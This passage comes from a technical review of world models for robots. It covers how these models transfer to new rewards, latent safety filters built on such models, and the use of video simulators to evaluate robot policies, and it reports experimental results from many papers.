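In one experiment, a simulated two-legged walker explored the standing task's environment for a million steps, and the researchers then asked for policies to stand, walk and run. The dynamics stayed the same, so only the reward changed. The best loss depended on what the agent observed. R2-Dreamer could transfer strongly when the agent sensed its own joints, while reconstruction worked particularly well from camera images when combined with curiosity or rewards for visiting rare states. In both cases, the best combinations performed nearly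 as well as an agent trained directly on the task.

In Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting in which achievements build on one another, reconstruction again did best overall, but the best combination reached only 51% of the score of an agent trained on the game's rewards. Many exploration signals did no better than random actions.

Training with the real reward closed much of the gap. The researchers kept the model and its recorded experience, trained a new policy and let the agent play for 500,000 steps. The best pre-trained agent scored 15.8, against 5.9 for one that started from scratch. An agent starting from scratch would have needed about 3.1 million steps to match that score.

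On the walker, longer training in imagination inside a fixed model improved both immediate performance and later learning. In Craftax, however, it improved the immediate score only up to 50,000 updates and made later learning worse. Keller and colleagues suggest that the model predicted familiar states well but not the steps needed for further progress, so longer training fit the policy more closely to what the model already covered.

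The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. Keller and colleagues note that the models also differed in their additional networks and loss weights, and they describe the result as a comparison of whole strategies. The exploration signals are computed from each model's own latent state, so the models also trained on different data. None of the three models uses the reward, so the experiment compares reconstruction with two forms of self-prediction but doesn't include a reward-driven model.

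The controlled comparison in *VPFlow*, where value training did at least as well as latent prediction, does include one. *VPFlow* also traced the states that the two models predicted on successful runs of a simulated manipulation task with camera images. The value-trained model's latent states drifted away from those the encoder produces on real trajectories, but they still moved towards higher value. The paper suggests that fitting the recorded transitions faithfully may limit generalisation to unseen goals.

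This is evidence that a value-trained model can serve many goals, but the goals all belong to one family, and the value function had learned to handle a range of them. Letcher and colleagues proved that values for enough different rewards determine the dynamics, which is a reason to expect such breadth to help. The drift remains a problem for any later check on the model. For example, a classifier trained to recognise unsafe states from the encoder's output would have to judge latent states unlike any it saw in training.

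### Writing the new reward on named quantities

A designer who knows the new reward still can't easily give it to a latent model, because no one can write "the tip is over the left target" in terms of the model's internal numbers. The usual remedy is to label old recordings with the new reward and train a new reward predictor on them. *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* (Tamassia, De Smet and Marra, 2026) avoids this step by having the model predict a few named quantities, such as the agent's coordinates, from which a fixed rule computes the reward.

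If $z$ is the latent state and $s$ the named quantities, the model's probability of reward $r$ is

$$\hat{p}(r \mid z) = \sum_{s} p(r \mid s)\,\hat{p}(s \mid z).$$

The network learns $\hat{p}(s \mid z)$ and the designer supplies the rule $p(r \mid s)$. In a grid with one rewarded cell, a model that gives the right column a probability of 0.9 and the right row 0.8 predicts the reward with probability 0.72. To move the goal, the designer changes the rule but not the network. The rest of the model is DreamerV3, which also reconstructs the observations.

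Tamassia and colleagues trained models to reach one goal in two- and three-dimensional four-room mazes, or to push boxes onto targets in the puzzle game Sokoban. They then moved the goal to the opposite side. Some models received the true coordinates at every training step, others only in a few places, and others never.

With the new rule, a tree search through the model solved many of the new tasks without further training. The table shows success rates averaged over the five environments.

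| Distance to the new goal | Coordinates known everywhere | Coordinates known in a few places |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 93% | 87% |
| Medium | 82% | 73% |
| Hard | 51% | 49% |

The same search succeeded in 79.3% of all trials with a perfect simulator and in 75.6% with the model that always received coordinates. Most failures therefore came from the search, which used only 256 expansions per step and no value estimates, rather than from the model.

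The researchers also trained new policies inside the models, again without practice on the new task. The models that always received coordinates adapted almost immediately in all five environments. Even when given recordings relabelled with the new reward, DreamerV3 adapted only in the smallest maze, and only when the researchers allowed the whole model to change.

This is the most direct recent evidence that a reconstruction model can fail after a change of reward, but the comparison is uneven. DreamerV3 never had the extra information in the coordinates. It had also failed to learn the original task reliably in the larger two-dimensional maze and in Sokoban, so poor transfer may not explain its failure there. Each agent again trained on data it had collected itself.

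The version that never received coordinates is a fairer comparison, because it also had to learn from relabelled recordings. It adapted in four of the five environments. That suggests the structure of the reward predictor helps even without labels, although the designer still chose which quantities to predict and supplied the training rule. The models that received coordinates learned the original tasks just as well without reconstruction, while DreamerV3 without reconstruction failed badly. Supervision on a few relevant quantities can therefore replace reconstruction on the original task, but it loses some information that reconstruction would have kept.

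The method makes clear which changes a designer can make safely. The designer could immediately write a rule that forbids the robot to enter a loading bay, because it needs only the robot's position, but a rule against tipping the water bowl needs a quantity that the model never learned to output. Mootz and colleagues' extra loss term for the cart's position had the same limit. If the model received coordinates in only a few places during training, it may also learn to output one of those places wherever the robot is, and the rule would then assign rewards or penalties to the wrong states.

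## Robot safety filters given constraints the model was not trained for

Moving a goal or a forbidden zone is easy when a model outputs the robot's coordinates, but many safety rules are hard to write as a formula based on positions and speeds. For example, people can recognise a spill from a soft bag in a photograph, but they can't easily define one mathematically. Latent safety filters learn such rules from labelled examples, so a new rule needs new labels.

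### How a latent safety filter works

The filter that Nakamura and colleagues built consists of three smaller networks on top of a world model. The failure classifier $\ell(z)$ learns from images labelled safe or unsafe, and gives safe latent states a positive score and failures a negative one. The safety value $V(z)$ is the lowest score the robot will meet from $z$ onwards if it acts as safely as it can. The fallback policy chooses the actions that keep this value highest. The safety value satisfies

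$$V(z) = \min\left\{\ell(z),\; \max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{z' \sim \hat{M}(\cdot \mid z,a)}\left[V(z')\right]\right\}.$$

A reinforcement-learning algorithm solves a slightly discounted version of this equation on trajectories generated by the world model, so this training does not require the robot to fail in the real world.

Suppose a robot holds an open bag of sweets and a classifier scores the current state 0.8. Lifting the bag slowly leads to states that score 0.6 and then 0.5. Jerking it leads to 0.4 and then −0.2, when the sweets land on the table. The safety value of the current state is 0.5, because the robot can still lift slowly. Just after a jerk, the classifier's score is 0.4 but the safety value is −0.2, because the robot can no longer prevent the spill. In a simulated test, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. The safety value turned negative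 at step 14, when the neighbouring blocks began to tip. The classifier did not report a failure until step 28, when they had fallen.

While the robot runs, the fallback policy takes over unless the safety value of the predicted next state is above a threshold. This reduced failures in the block test from 36% to 20% of 50 trials. On a real arm with a bag of sweets, a badly trained policy caused 64% fewer spills with this filter.

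The minimum in the equation suits rules that something must never happen, because later good states cannot make up for a failure. Averaging over next states weakens this protection. Suppose the delivery robot must never enter a crowded hall, and an empty hall scores 1 while a crowded one scores −1. An action that commits the robot to Route A has a value of $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times (-1) = 0.2$. With a threshold of zero, the filter approves the action, although it breaks the rule four times in ten. Nakamura and colleagues mention that the filter could use the worst of several sampled outcomes instead of the average.

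To add a constraint, the engineer labels recordings and trains a new classifier, then trains a new safety value and fallback policy in the model's imagination. The encoder and latent dynamics can stay the same, but the recordings must already show the failure. Of the 1,300 recordings for the bag task, 150 ended in a deliberate spill. Gaps in the recorded actions can also make the filter misjudge which states are safe. When Nakamura and colleagues trained a model of a car on data without right turns, the filter treated a state as unsafe whenever only a right turn could avoid the obstacle.

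### Overheated wax and spilled rice

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested what happens when the latent state lacks the information that a rule depends on. A real robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate, and the wax had to stay at or below 72°C. The arm's ordinary policy kept the pan where it was, so the filter had to lift it in time. They trained one world model on camera images and another on camera and infrared images, using 180 recordings of a person lifting the pan. The safety labels for both came from the infrared images.

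The filter with infrared lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials, but the camera-only filter let it overheat in 17 of 20. On average, the camera-only filter took over well before the limit, but its fallback policy usually left the pan on the hotplate. Its world model predicted the effects of lifting poorly. In predictions 16 steps ahead, it wrongly forecast overheating in 15% of cases, against 0.4% for the model with infrared. If a model predicts overheating even when the pan is lifted, a policy trained inside it gains little from lifting.

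In an extreme, simulated version of the problem, a car heats up inside a hot zone, and the camera images show the damage only after the car has left. The fallback policy trained on these images stopped the car inside the zone, where the images would never show a burn. With infrared images, the policy accelerated out of the zone.

More safety labels would probably not have helped, because the camera images contained too little information about temperature. Kim and colleagues had already included the constraint in the loss by letting the classifier's training adjust the whole wax model. The burner and pan system described earlier is a theoretical version of this case. Mootz and colleagues proved that no monitor using only that system's latent states and actions can distinguish a safe run from an unsafe one, so an engineer has to change the encoder or its inputs.

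In another test, the camera could show a failure only after it happened. An arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either full of rice or empty. The camera could see rice on the plate but not inside the bottle, while a touch sensor in the gripper could detect whether the bottle held rice. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that caused one. The model with touch made this mistake once.

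Kim and colleagues propose a diagnostic for finding such gaps before a robot is in use. Let $Y$ be the safety label, $X$ the encoded observation and $H$ the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. They estimate the share of the uncertainty about the label that the observation removes:

$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)} = 1 - \frac{H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}.$$

The result is 0 if the observation gives no information about safety and 1 if it removes all uncertainty about it. For the wax, it was 0.221 with the camera and 0.801 with infrared. The accuracy of a simple classifier on the same data differed much less, at 87% with the camera and 97% with infrared. Accuracy is misleading when failures are rare, because if nine images in ten are safe, a classifier that always answers "safe" scores 90% without using the image.

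For the rice, the camera scored 0.962 because a spill is easy to see once it has happened. The diagnostic therefore misses failures that a model can detect but not predict, so an engineer also has to check the model's predictions. Average accuracy does not reveal the problem here either, since both rice models correctly predicted the outcome of about 98% of held-out recordings. Where their predictions differed, the model with touch was right in three cases out of four.

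For the wax, Kim and colleagues found a remedy that needs infrared images only during training. They trained another model that receives camera images but must also reconstruct the infrared images. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, although its encoder scored only 0.15 on the diagnostic. Predicting infrared images seems to have improved the model's forecast of what lifting does, but the robot still could not measure the temperature. The filter therefore took over earlier than the one with infrared inputs, at an average infrared brightness of 0.52 instead of 0.70 (0.75 counts as overheating). Its timing also varied more. Like the extra loss term for the cart's position, this remedy works only if the designer knows the constraint before training.

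For the rice, Kim and colleagues kept the models and changed the filter's threshold by conformal calibration. This method sets the threshold from the model's scores on recorded failures, so that only a chosen share of those failures would have passed the filter. If new failures come from the same distribution, the filter will miss about that share of them. They recorded 50 spills and chose a miss rate of 12%, which puts the threshold at the sixth-lowest predicted probability. The threshold was 0.02 for the camera-only model and 0.24 for the model with touch.

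Both calibrated filters let 14% of the spills through, close to the target. When the bottle was empty, the filter with touch allowed 60% of the harmless pours and the camera-only filter allowed 18%. Calibration can therefore make a filter with a poor model safer, but only by making it refuse many safe actions.

### How much caution an encoder forces on a filter

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, propose a way to measure how cautious a safety filter is from recorded data. They sort the recorded actions into cells that group similar actions taken in similar latent states. They define overlap as the share of safe recorded actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one.

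| Cell | Safe actions | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 0 |
| B | 300 | 10 |
| C | 100 | 90 |

The overlap is $(300+100)/900$, or 0.44. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no unsafe action must refuse both B and C, which contain 400 of the 900 safe actions. Mootz and colleagues prove by the same argument that, in general, the overlap is the smallest share of safe actions such a filter must refuse if it is to accept no unsafe action in the data. If the engineer can tolerate missing 10 of the 100 unsafe actions, the filter can accept cell B and refuse only 100 safe actions.

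The overlap depends on the size of the cells, and a trained classifier can separate actions within a cell, so the theorem doesn't limit a real filter's performance. It lets researchers compare encoders at the same resolution using labelled recordings, without knowing the true state.

The researchers compared three encoders in a simulated maze, where a planner steers a ball to a goal past a block in a random position. The encoders receive two successive camera images and the ball's position and velocity, so only the images show the block. The filter checks five pushes at a time and brakes the ball when it refuses them. An action counts as unsafe if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking. The data were 3,000 episodes of random actions.

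The first filter uses the planner's own latent state, from a world model trained without safety labels. The second uses the same kind of world model, but trained with safety labels added to its loss. The third leaves the planner's model unchanged and adds a separate encoder trained only to predict safety. The researchers calibrated all three filters to miss 2% of unsafe actions. They also built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other.

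| Measure | Planner's latent state | Labels added to the world model | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Unsafe actions accepted | 0.018 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Unsafe actions accepted, when the block is the hazard | 0.153 | 0.116 | 0.029 |
| Scene pairs told apart | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| Safe actions refused | 0.302 | 0.318 | 0.161 |

The planner's encoder leaves the block out of its latent states, which were almost identical for the two scenes of a pair. The filter using those states gave the same answer for both scenes in all 600 pairs. The encoder was trained to predict its next latent state and to infer the actions that connect one state to another, and neither task requires information about a block that the ball rarely touches. Adding the safety labels changed little, perhaps because they were only one part of a larger loss.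 The separate encoder kept information about the block, and using it roughly halved the refusals.

All three filters met the 2% target, including the one that could not detect the block. Most unsafe actions involve the walls, and a filter can detect those from the ball's position, so it can meet the overall target while missing 15% of the hazards caused by the block. Meeting a target on average therefore does not show that a filter enforces each of its rules.

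The same small classifier refused 26% of the safe actions when given the exact positions of the ball and the block, more than it did with the separate encoder's latent state. Part of that encoder's advantage may therefore come from presenting the information in a form the classifier can use more easily. At a looser target of 20% missed hazards, all three filters refused about 4% of the safe actions, so the choice of encoder matters most when the safety requirement is strict.

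Mootz and colleagues then ran the planner with each filter in 150 episodes, of which 109 had a goal that the ball could reach. An episode ended at the first contact.

| Filter | Goals reached | Stopped short of the goal | Episodes ending at a wall | Episodes ending at the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| Exact state | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |
| Planner's latent state | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
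| Labels added to the world model | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

With the separate encoder, the ball reached as many goals as it did without a filter and had far fewer contacts. It still hit walls in 6% of episodes, more often than with the other filters. The filters on the two world models stopped the ball in most episodes, so their low contact rate comes partly from failing at the task. The 2% target applies to random actions like those in the data, not to actions chosen by a planner, which the researchers leave to future work. They tested one maze and one world model.

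### Constraints supplied while the robot runs

An engineer could train one filter on many constraints at once instead of training a new filter for each. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo et al., 2025) lets the user specify the constraint with an image of the situation to avoid. The encoder converts this image into a latent state $z_c$, and any state similar enough to $z_c$ counts as a failure. The safety value $V(z; z_c)$ takes $z_c$ as a second input. During training, the algorithm picks random images from the world model's data and treats each as the situation to avoid.

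In a simulated car task, a filter based on similarity between raw latent states classified 48% of unsafe states as safe. AnySafe therefore uses a small network, the failure projector, trained on pairs of images labelled with the distance between the two car positions. This reduced the rate to 8%, compared with 4% for a filter built for one fixed obstacle. AnySafe's fallback policy kept the car safe from 92% of starting states, and the fixed filter's policy from 91%.

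Agrawal and colleagues tested AnySafe on a real arm that swept sweets across a table, with the forbidden area specified by a user's image of sweets in it. They compared it with three fixed filters, each built for one area, using whichever best matched the image. In replays of 30 recorded sweeps towards forbidden areas, the sweets were too close to the forbidden position less than 2% of the time with AnySafe. The fixed filters failed to enforce constraints that did not match their areas. When the image showed a position between two of those areas, AnySafe detected the danger but none of the fixed filters did.

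All these constraints concern the position of the car or the sweets. The projector needed position labels, which came from 300 recordings in the sweeping task, and AnySafe accepts only images like those in the world model's training data. An image of overheated wax would not work unless the latent state and the projector both reflected temperature. In one of the paper's tests, the car's filter received the projected states instead of the full latent states. The fallback policy then kept the car safe from only 50% of starting states, because the projector keeps the car's position and discards its heading.

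*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) describes a single safety filter that lets the user write the constraint in words, such as "avoid the milk box". The filter was trained in a simulator rather than in a world model, and its latent state comes from a large pretrained robot policy that handles images and language. On a task of moving a block past obstacles, the filter had a collision rate of 46%, against 56% for separate filters trained for each object and 76% with no filter. On a table-wiping task, its collision rate was 72%, against 58% for the separate filters.

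The researchers then named objects that the filter had not seen in training and had the controller steer straight at them. Collisions rose from 26% with familiar objects to 52% in the block task, and from 38% to 56% in the wiping task. The filter lost much of its effect even though the type of rule stayed the same. These constraints were partly new to the model, whereas in AnySafe the user picks from situations the model has seen.

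Training a filter for a new constraint also requires labelled failures. Tabbara and colleagues asked eleven vision-language models whether single images showed a named object being disturbed. The best model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56% of the failures and 95% of the safe images. A filter trained on such labels would learn to treat the missed failures as safe, so the researchers computed the labels from exact positions in the simulator.

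### Filters that respond to uncertainty or error

The methods described so far need someone to specify the constraint. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, also guard against hazards that nobody has labelled, by treating the world model's uncertainty as a danger. When they simulated a car driving into a region absent from the training data, the world model predicted that the car would jump back to a safe place, so an ordinary filter would classify the manoeuvre as safe.

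The UNISafe filter adds several networks that each predict the next latent state. It measures how much their predictions disagree beyond the randomness that each network predicts, and counts a transition as a failure if the disagreement is above a calibrated threshold. In one test, a car had to stay out of two strips at the edges of its area, and none of the 1,000 training recordings entered them. UNISafe still correctly classified 93% of the safe states and 95% of the unsafe ones.

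In a harder simulation, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The policy failed in 41% of 1,000 trials without a filter, 30% with an ordinary latent filter, and 20% with UNISafe. But UNISafe overrode 38% of the actions, compared with 7% for the ordinary filter, and left 8% of the trials unfinished, compared with 1%. The researchers also replayed 50 recordings of a real arm toppling a Jenga tower, and fewer replays ended in a collapse with UNISafe than with the ordinary filter.

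Uncertainty can substitute for a missing constraint only when the hazard is unfamiliar to the model. If a cleaning robot's recordings include many tipped water bowls, and its encoder captures them, its model may predict the next spill confidently, in which case UNISafe will let the robot proceed unless someone has labelled spills as failures.

Disagreement can also stay low when the predictions are wrong. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026, *Biased Dreams*) found that in the type of latent dynamics Dreamer agents use, disagreement reflects local uncertainty but does not reliably reflect the error that builds up over long imagined runs. The imagined states drift towards familiar regions, where the networks agree even as the predictions move further from reality.

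Cao and Bansal showed the same weakness in the filter UNISafe. They trained a car's world model on normal ground, then added a slippery zone where the car moves 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe's uncertainty stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle. The filter in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) adjusts its threshold while the robot runs, based on the gap between its safety value and the target used to train that value. This gap stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, because the value and the target came from the same faulty model.

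Cao and Bansal's own filter, which widens its safety margin when predicted latent states differ from observed ones, detected the change at once and steered the car away. They also tested it on a real arm that throws a tomato into a bin with a dustpan, in 480 runs that replayed good and bad throws. When they fed the models delayed images, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best competing one. It takes about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the others but fast enough for a robot that acts 15 times a second. It reacts only after an error has appeared, and it often left simulated tasks unfinished because the ordinary policy had not learned to resume after an interruption.

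These filters correct a model's errors about the things it represents. As with the cart that left its track, they would do little in the maze, because the planner's latent state there is almost the same wherever the block is.

### Predictive models and task-specific encoders

Most of these world models learned by general prediction. The wax model reconstructs images, the rice and sweeping models predict features from a general-purpose image network, and the maze model predicts its own next latent state. General prediction can therefore miss constraints too, so these results don't show that decision-aware training is worse. None of the studies built a filter on a model trained mainly on rewards and values, such as MuZero's, so they don't show whether such a model would lose more of the information a constraint needs.

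The encoder that did best in the maze was trained for one narrow task. It compresses the images to 16 numbers, keeps the ball's position and velocity, and learns only whether an action ends in a contact and how long the ball takes to brake. It encoded the block because the safety labels depended on it, but, like a model trained only on dust values, it was not trained to record a painted patch of floor that the owner might later put off limits. Mootz and colleagues did not test a second constraint.

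Using a separate encoder for each rule limits this problem, because each encoder reads the original images and can recover details that the planner's model has dropped. Information that the sensors never recorded, such as the heat of the wax, is still missing.

Each new rule also needs its own examples of failure. To calibrate a filter to a miss rate $\delta$, an engineer needs at least $1/\delta - 1$ recorded failures, which is 49 for a 2% rate and 999 for a 0.1% rate. If the failures are too dangerous or costly to stage on a real robot, they have to come from a simulator, and the quality of the calibration then depends on how closely the simulator matches reality.

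## General simulators used to evaluate policies and run safety checks

A realistic enough simulator could supply the accidents needed to calibrate a filter, and could also be used to test any policy against any rule, including rules that its designers never considered. Several groups are trying to build one by training large models to predict video from a robot's actions. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) gives the main argument for this approach, which is that robots have many tasks and policies but only one physical world, so a single model can learn from all their recordings and, in principle, evaluate any policy on any task. Theory suggests that such a model needs far more data than a narrow one, but video is plentiful.

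### Gemini Robotics policies in a Veo simulator

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team, compares a video simulator with more than 1,600 trials on real robots. The team built the simulator by fine-tuning Veo 2, a text-to-video model, on robot recordings. The simulator takes the current images from a robot's four cameras and a planned sequence of arm positions, then generates the images that should follow. The policy chooses its next actions from these generated images, so a whole episode can run without a robot.

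The evaluation covered eight versions of one Gemini Robotics policy, which controls a two-armed robot from images and written instructions. It used 80 combinations of scene and instruction across five tasks, such as putting grapes into a box. Each simulated episode lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it succeeded. The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately. Its success rates were lower than the real ones but correlated strongly with them.

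The team measured agreement in two ways. The Pearson correlation is 1 when the predicted success rates lie on a rising straight line against the real ones, however far off they are. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how much the errors in ranking matter. If $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$, it is

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\,|R_i - R_j|\cdot\mathbf{1}\left[\text{the simulator puts } i \text{ and } j \text{ in the wrong order}\right].$$

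Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 60% and 55% of real trials, and the simulator predicts 50%, 30% and 35%. It ranks the last two in the wrong order. Their real success rates differ by 5 points, so the MMRV is $(0 + 0.05 + 0.05)/3$, or about 0.03. The correlation is 0.91. Both figures look good even though every prediction is 20 to 30 points too low.

The team then tested scenes unlike those in training. They used an image-editing model to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle, and built matching scenes in reality. For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would affect its performance least and the unfamiliar object most. The MMRV was 0.06 and the correlation 0.86, though over only a handful of conditions. The videos also showed why the policy failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it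 often reached for a familiar banana instead.

This is good evidence that one model can work for many scenes, but weaker evidence about unfamiliar policies, because all eight policies were versions of the same one.

The team also used the simulator to search for unsafe behaviour. They generated scenes with a hazard and an ambiguous request, so that the danger depended on what the robot did. In one generated video, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. When the team staged these scenes with real props, the robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

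A video simulator can therefore find real hazards before anyone risks a robot or a person. But these are individual examples, and Yu and colleagues classify the safety findings as qualitative. Without error rates, we can't tell how many predicted dangers were false alarms or, more importantly, how many real dangers the simulator missed.

### Policies unlike those in the training data

Quevedo and colleagues tested unfamiliar behaviour directly in an early version of *WorldGym*. They used LIBERO, a conventional robot simulator, as a stand-in for the real world, and trained a video model on data that included LIBERO runs of a policy called OpenVLA. They then evaluated OpenVLA inside the video model, both unmodified and with random noise added to its actions. A vision-language model judged success.

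| Policy and tasks | Success rate in LIBERO | Success rate in the video model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, spatial tasks | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| OpenVLA, object tasks | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| OpenVLA, goal tasks | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| OpenVLA, long tasks | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| OpenVLA with noise of 0.1, all tasks | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| OpenVLA with noise of 0.2, all tasks | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| OpenVLA with noise of 0.5, all tasks | 0.00 | 0.12 |

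The video model underestimated the familiar policy and greatly overestimated the noisy ones. Quevedo and colleagues conclude that it is more likely to hallucinate success when the actions are unfamiliar. They also note that it preserved the ranking, which is true among the noisy policies and across the four groups of tasks, but not between OpenVLA without noise and the policy with the least noise. Averaged over the four groups, OpenVLA without noise scores 0.67 in LIBERO but 0.42 in the video model, where the policy with the least noise scores 0.50. Choosing by the video model's scores would therefore favour a policy that almost always fails in LIBERO. The 0.50 has a standard error of 0.15, so the order in the video model is uncertain, but in LIBERO OpenVLA without noise leads by almost 0.6.

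The published version of *WorldGym* reports a high correlation with success rates on real robots. According to the *WorldGym* project page, rankings also hold across policy versions, sizes and training checkpoints, but realistic object interaction remains difficult.

### Newer tests of agreement

The strongest published correlation comes from *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models*, which evaluated eight general-purpose robot policies in 4,188 simulated episodes. The simulated scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 with RoboArena, a leaderboard of real-world tests. The rank correlation was 0.970, about the value that results from swapping two neighbours in a ranking of eight policies. Runway's report on its own model, *Accelerating robot policy evaluation*, gives a Pearson correlation of 0.95 for eight policies. For that report, about ten people rated each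 of 1,450 simulated episodes.

These correlations compare policies, but others also compare tasks. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) ran three policies on 17 tasks in five video models, and computed correlations within each policy and over all 51 policy-task pairs. A correlation over such pairs can be high just because some tasks are hard for every policy, so it may reveal little about which policy is best.

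In *WorldArena*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 14 video models in several roles. This is a different system from the WorldArena compared with RoboArena. To test policy evaluation, they trained five versions of one policy on between 10% and 100% of the data and ran each in two models that take robot actions as input. Success in Ctrl-World correlated strongly with success in a conventional simulator, while the correlation for Cosmos-Predict 2.5 was weaker. Both models overestimated success throughout, which Shang and colleagues attribute partly to overfitting to successful recordings. Veo underestimated success, so an engineer can't correct every new simulator with the same adjustment.

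Visual quality was a poor guide to usefulness. Their overall video-quality score correlated at 0.825 with human ratings but only 0.360 with success at planning robot actions. Ctrl-World's images scored 0.35 for sharpness, against 0.66 for the commercial model Veo 3.1, but its robot arm followed the correct path far better (0.48 against 0.12). *World-in-World* (Zhang, 2026) also found that controllability matters more than visual quality. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) similarly found, in more than 324,000 policy-evaluation episodes with seven world models, that consistency over long episodes and accurate response to robot actions mattered more than short-term realism.

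### Likely futures and the results of chosen actions

Controllability matters because a model can predict what usually happens next without predicting what an action will cause. Yu and colleagues write the two predictions as

$$P(o_{t+1:t+H} \mid h_t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(o_{t+1:t+H} \mid h_t, \mathrm{do}(a_{t:t+H-1})),$$

where $h_t$ is the history so far and $o$ stands for the next $H$ observations. The first, observational prediction, describes what tends to follow such a history in the recordings. The second, interventional prediction, describes what follows if someone sets the actions, whatever the recorded policy would have done. Zhu draws a similar line between passive and action-conditioned models.

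Suppose a cleaning robot has approached a water bowl 1,000 times. It braked 990 times without a spill and drove on ten times, spilling the water eight times. The observational probability of a spill is 0.8%, but the probability if the robot drives on is 80%. A model that ignores its action input predicts 0.8% for both actions. It does well on average, because 99.2% of the recordings contain no spill, but a safety filter that uses it will approve driving on.

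A counterfactual check therefore needs interventional predictions. Recordings support these only if they contain enough examples of the action in question and no unrecorded factor influences both the choice of action and its result. For example, if a person steered the robot and drove on only after noticing that the bowl was empty, driving on would look harmless in the recordings, and more recordings of the same kind would not correct this.

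Videos of people contain no robot commands, so a world model that learns from them needs a separate network to infer the actions, and that network's errors affect every prediction. Yu and colleagues argue that resetting the scene and trying again doesn't solve this problem, because such a test evaluates the whole pipeline instead of the world model alone.

The direct way to test whether a model responds to actions is to start twice from the same situation, take a different action each time, and check whether the model predicts the difference. This is easy in a conventional simulator, which can restore an exact state, but hard on a real robot and sometimes impossible outdoors. An easier test is to shuffle the actions among recordings and measure how much the model's error rises. If the error hardly rises, the model's predictions hardly depend on the actions.

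### What papers measure

Yu and colleagues reviewed the literature on world models for robots and other agents that act in the physical world. They sorted the measures they found into levels, with higher levels giving more direct evidence that a model supports decisions.

| Level | Question the test answers |
|---|---|
| 0. Visual plausibility | Does the video look real? |
| 1. Logged-future prediction | Does it match what happened next in a recording? |
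| 2. Semantic alignment | Does it fit the instruction and the scene? |
| 3. Physical plausibility | Does it obey basic physics? |
| 4. Action controllability | Does changing the action change the outcome correctly? |
| 5. Outcome fidelity | Are the predicted successes, rewards and broken constraints right? |
| 6. Policy ranking | Do policies come out in the same order as in reality? |
| 7. Use in optimisation | Do real decisions improve when a planner or training method uses the model? |

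A model can reach a high level without reaching a lower one. For example, a model that predicts only latent states produces no video but may be excellent for planning.

About forty of the surveyed works concern training policies, evaluating them or generating data for them, so these are the most likely to make claims about decisions. Their most common measures are how well the world model predicts recorded futures and how well the final policy succeeds, and many report only these two. Final success also depends on the reward model and the optimiser, so it doesn't isolate the world model's contribution. Only about a dozen works measure how well the world model ranks policies.

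Essentially none measures what Yu and colleagues call the exploitability gap. If $\hat{\pi}$ is a policy optimised inside the model, the gap is its predicted return minus its real one:

$$\text{XGap} = \hat{J}(\hat{\pi}) - J(\hat{\pi}).$$

Suppose a policy succeeds 60% of the time in the model and 55% in reality. After training inside the model, it succeeds 95% of the time there but 50% in reality. The gap has grown from 5 points to 45, and the policy has become worse in reality. In Quevedo and colleagues' test, OpenVLA with a noise of 0.1 had a predicted success rate of 50% but a success rate of 9% in LIBERO, a gap of 41 points even though the policy had not been optimised in the model.

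A high correlation between simulated and actual performance over a fixed set of policies is weak evidence that a simulator will rank a changed policy correctly. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar versions of a policy may misrank one that reaches new states or exploits a fault in the simulation. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) raises the same concern about policies trained inside learned simulators.

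Some newer work does test optimised policies outside the model. *World-Gymnast* (2026) trains robot policies by reinforcement learning inside *WorldGym* and tests them on real arms. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) trains policies inside each world model and tests them in a conventional simulator. Either procedure would measure the exploitability gap if the researchers also compared the final policies' predicted and actual success.

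Yu and colleagues propose that anyone who presents a world model for decisions should declare a "decision contract" that names the tasks, the class of policies, the kind of actions, the time horizon and the intended use. Developers would also list the outcomes that count, such as object positions, contacts and safety conditions. A contract for the cleaning robot might cover ranking a set of driving policies by dust collected over ten minutes, and the owner would then know that it does not cover the water bowl.

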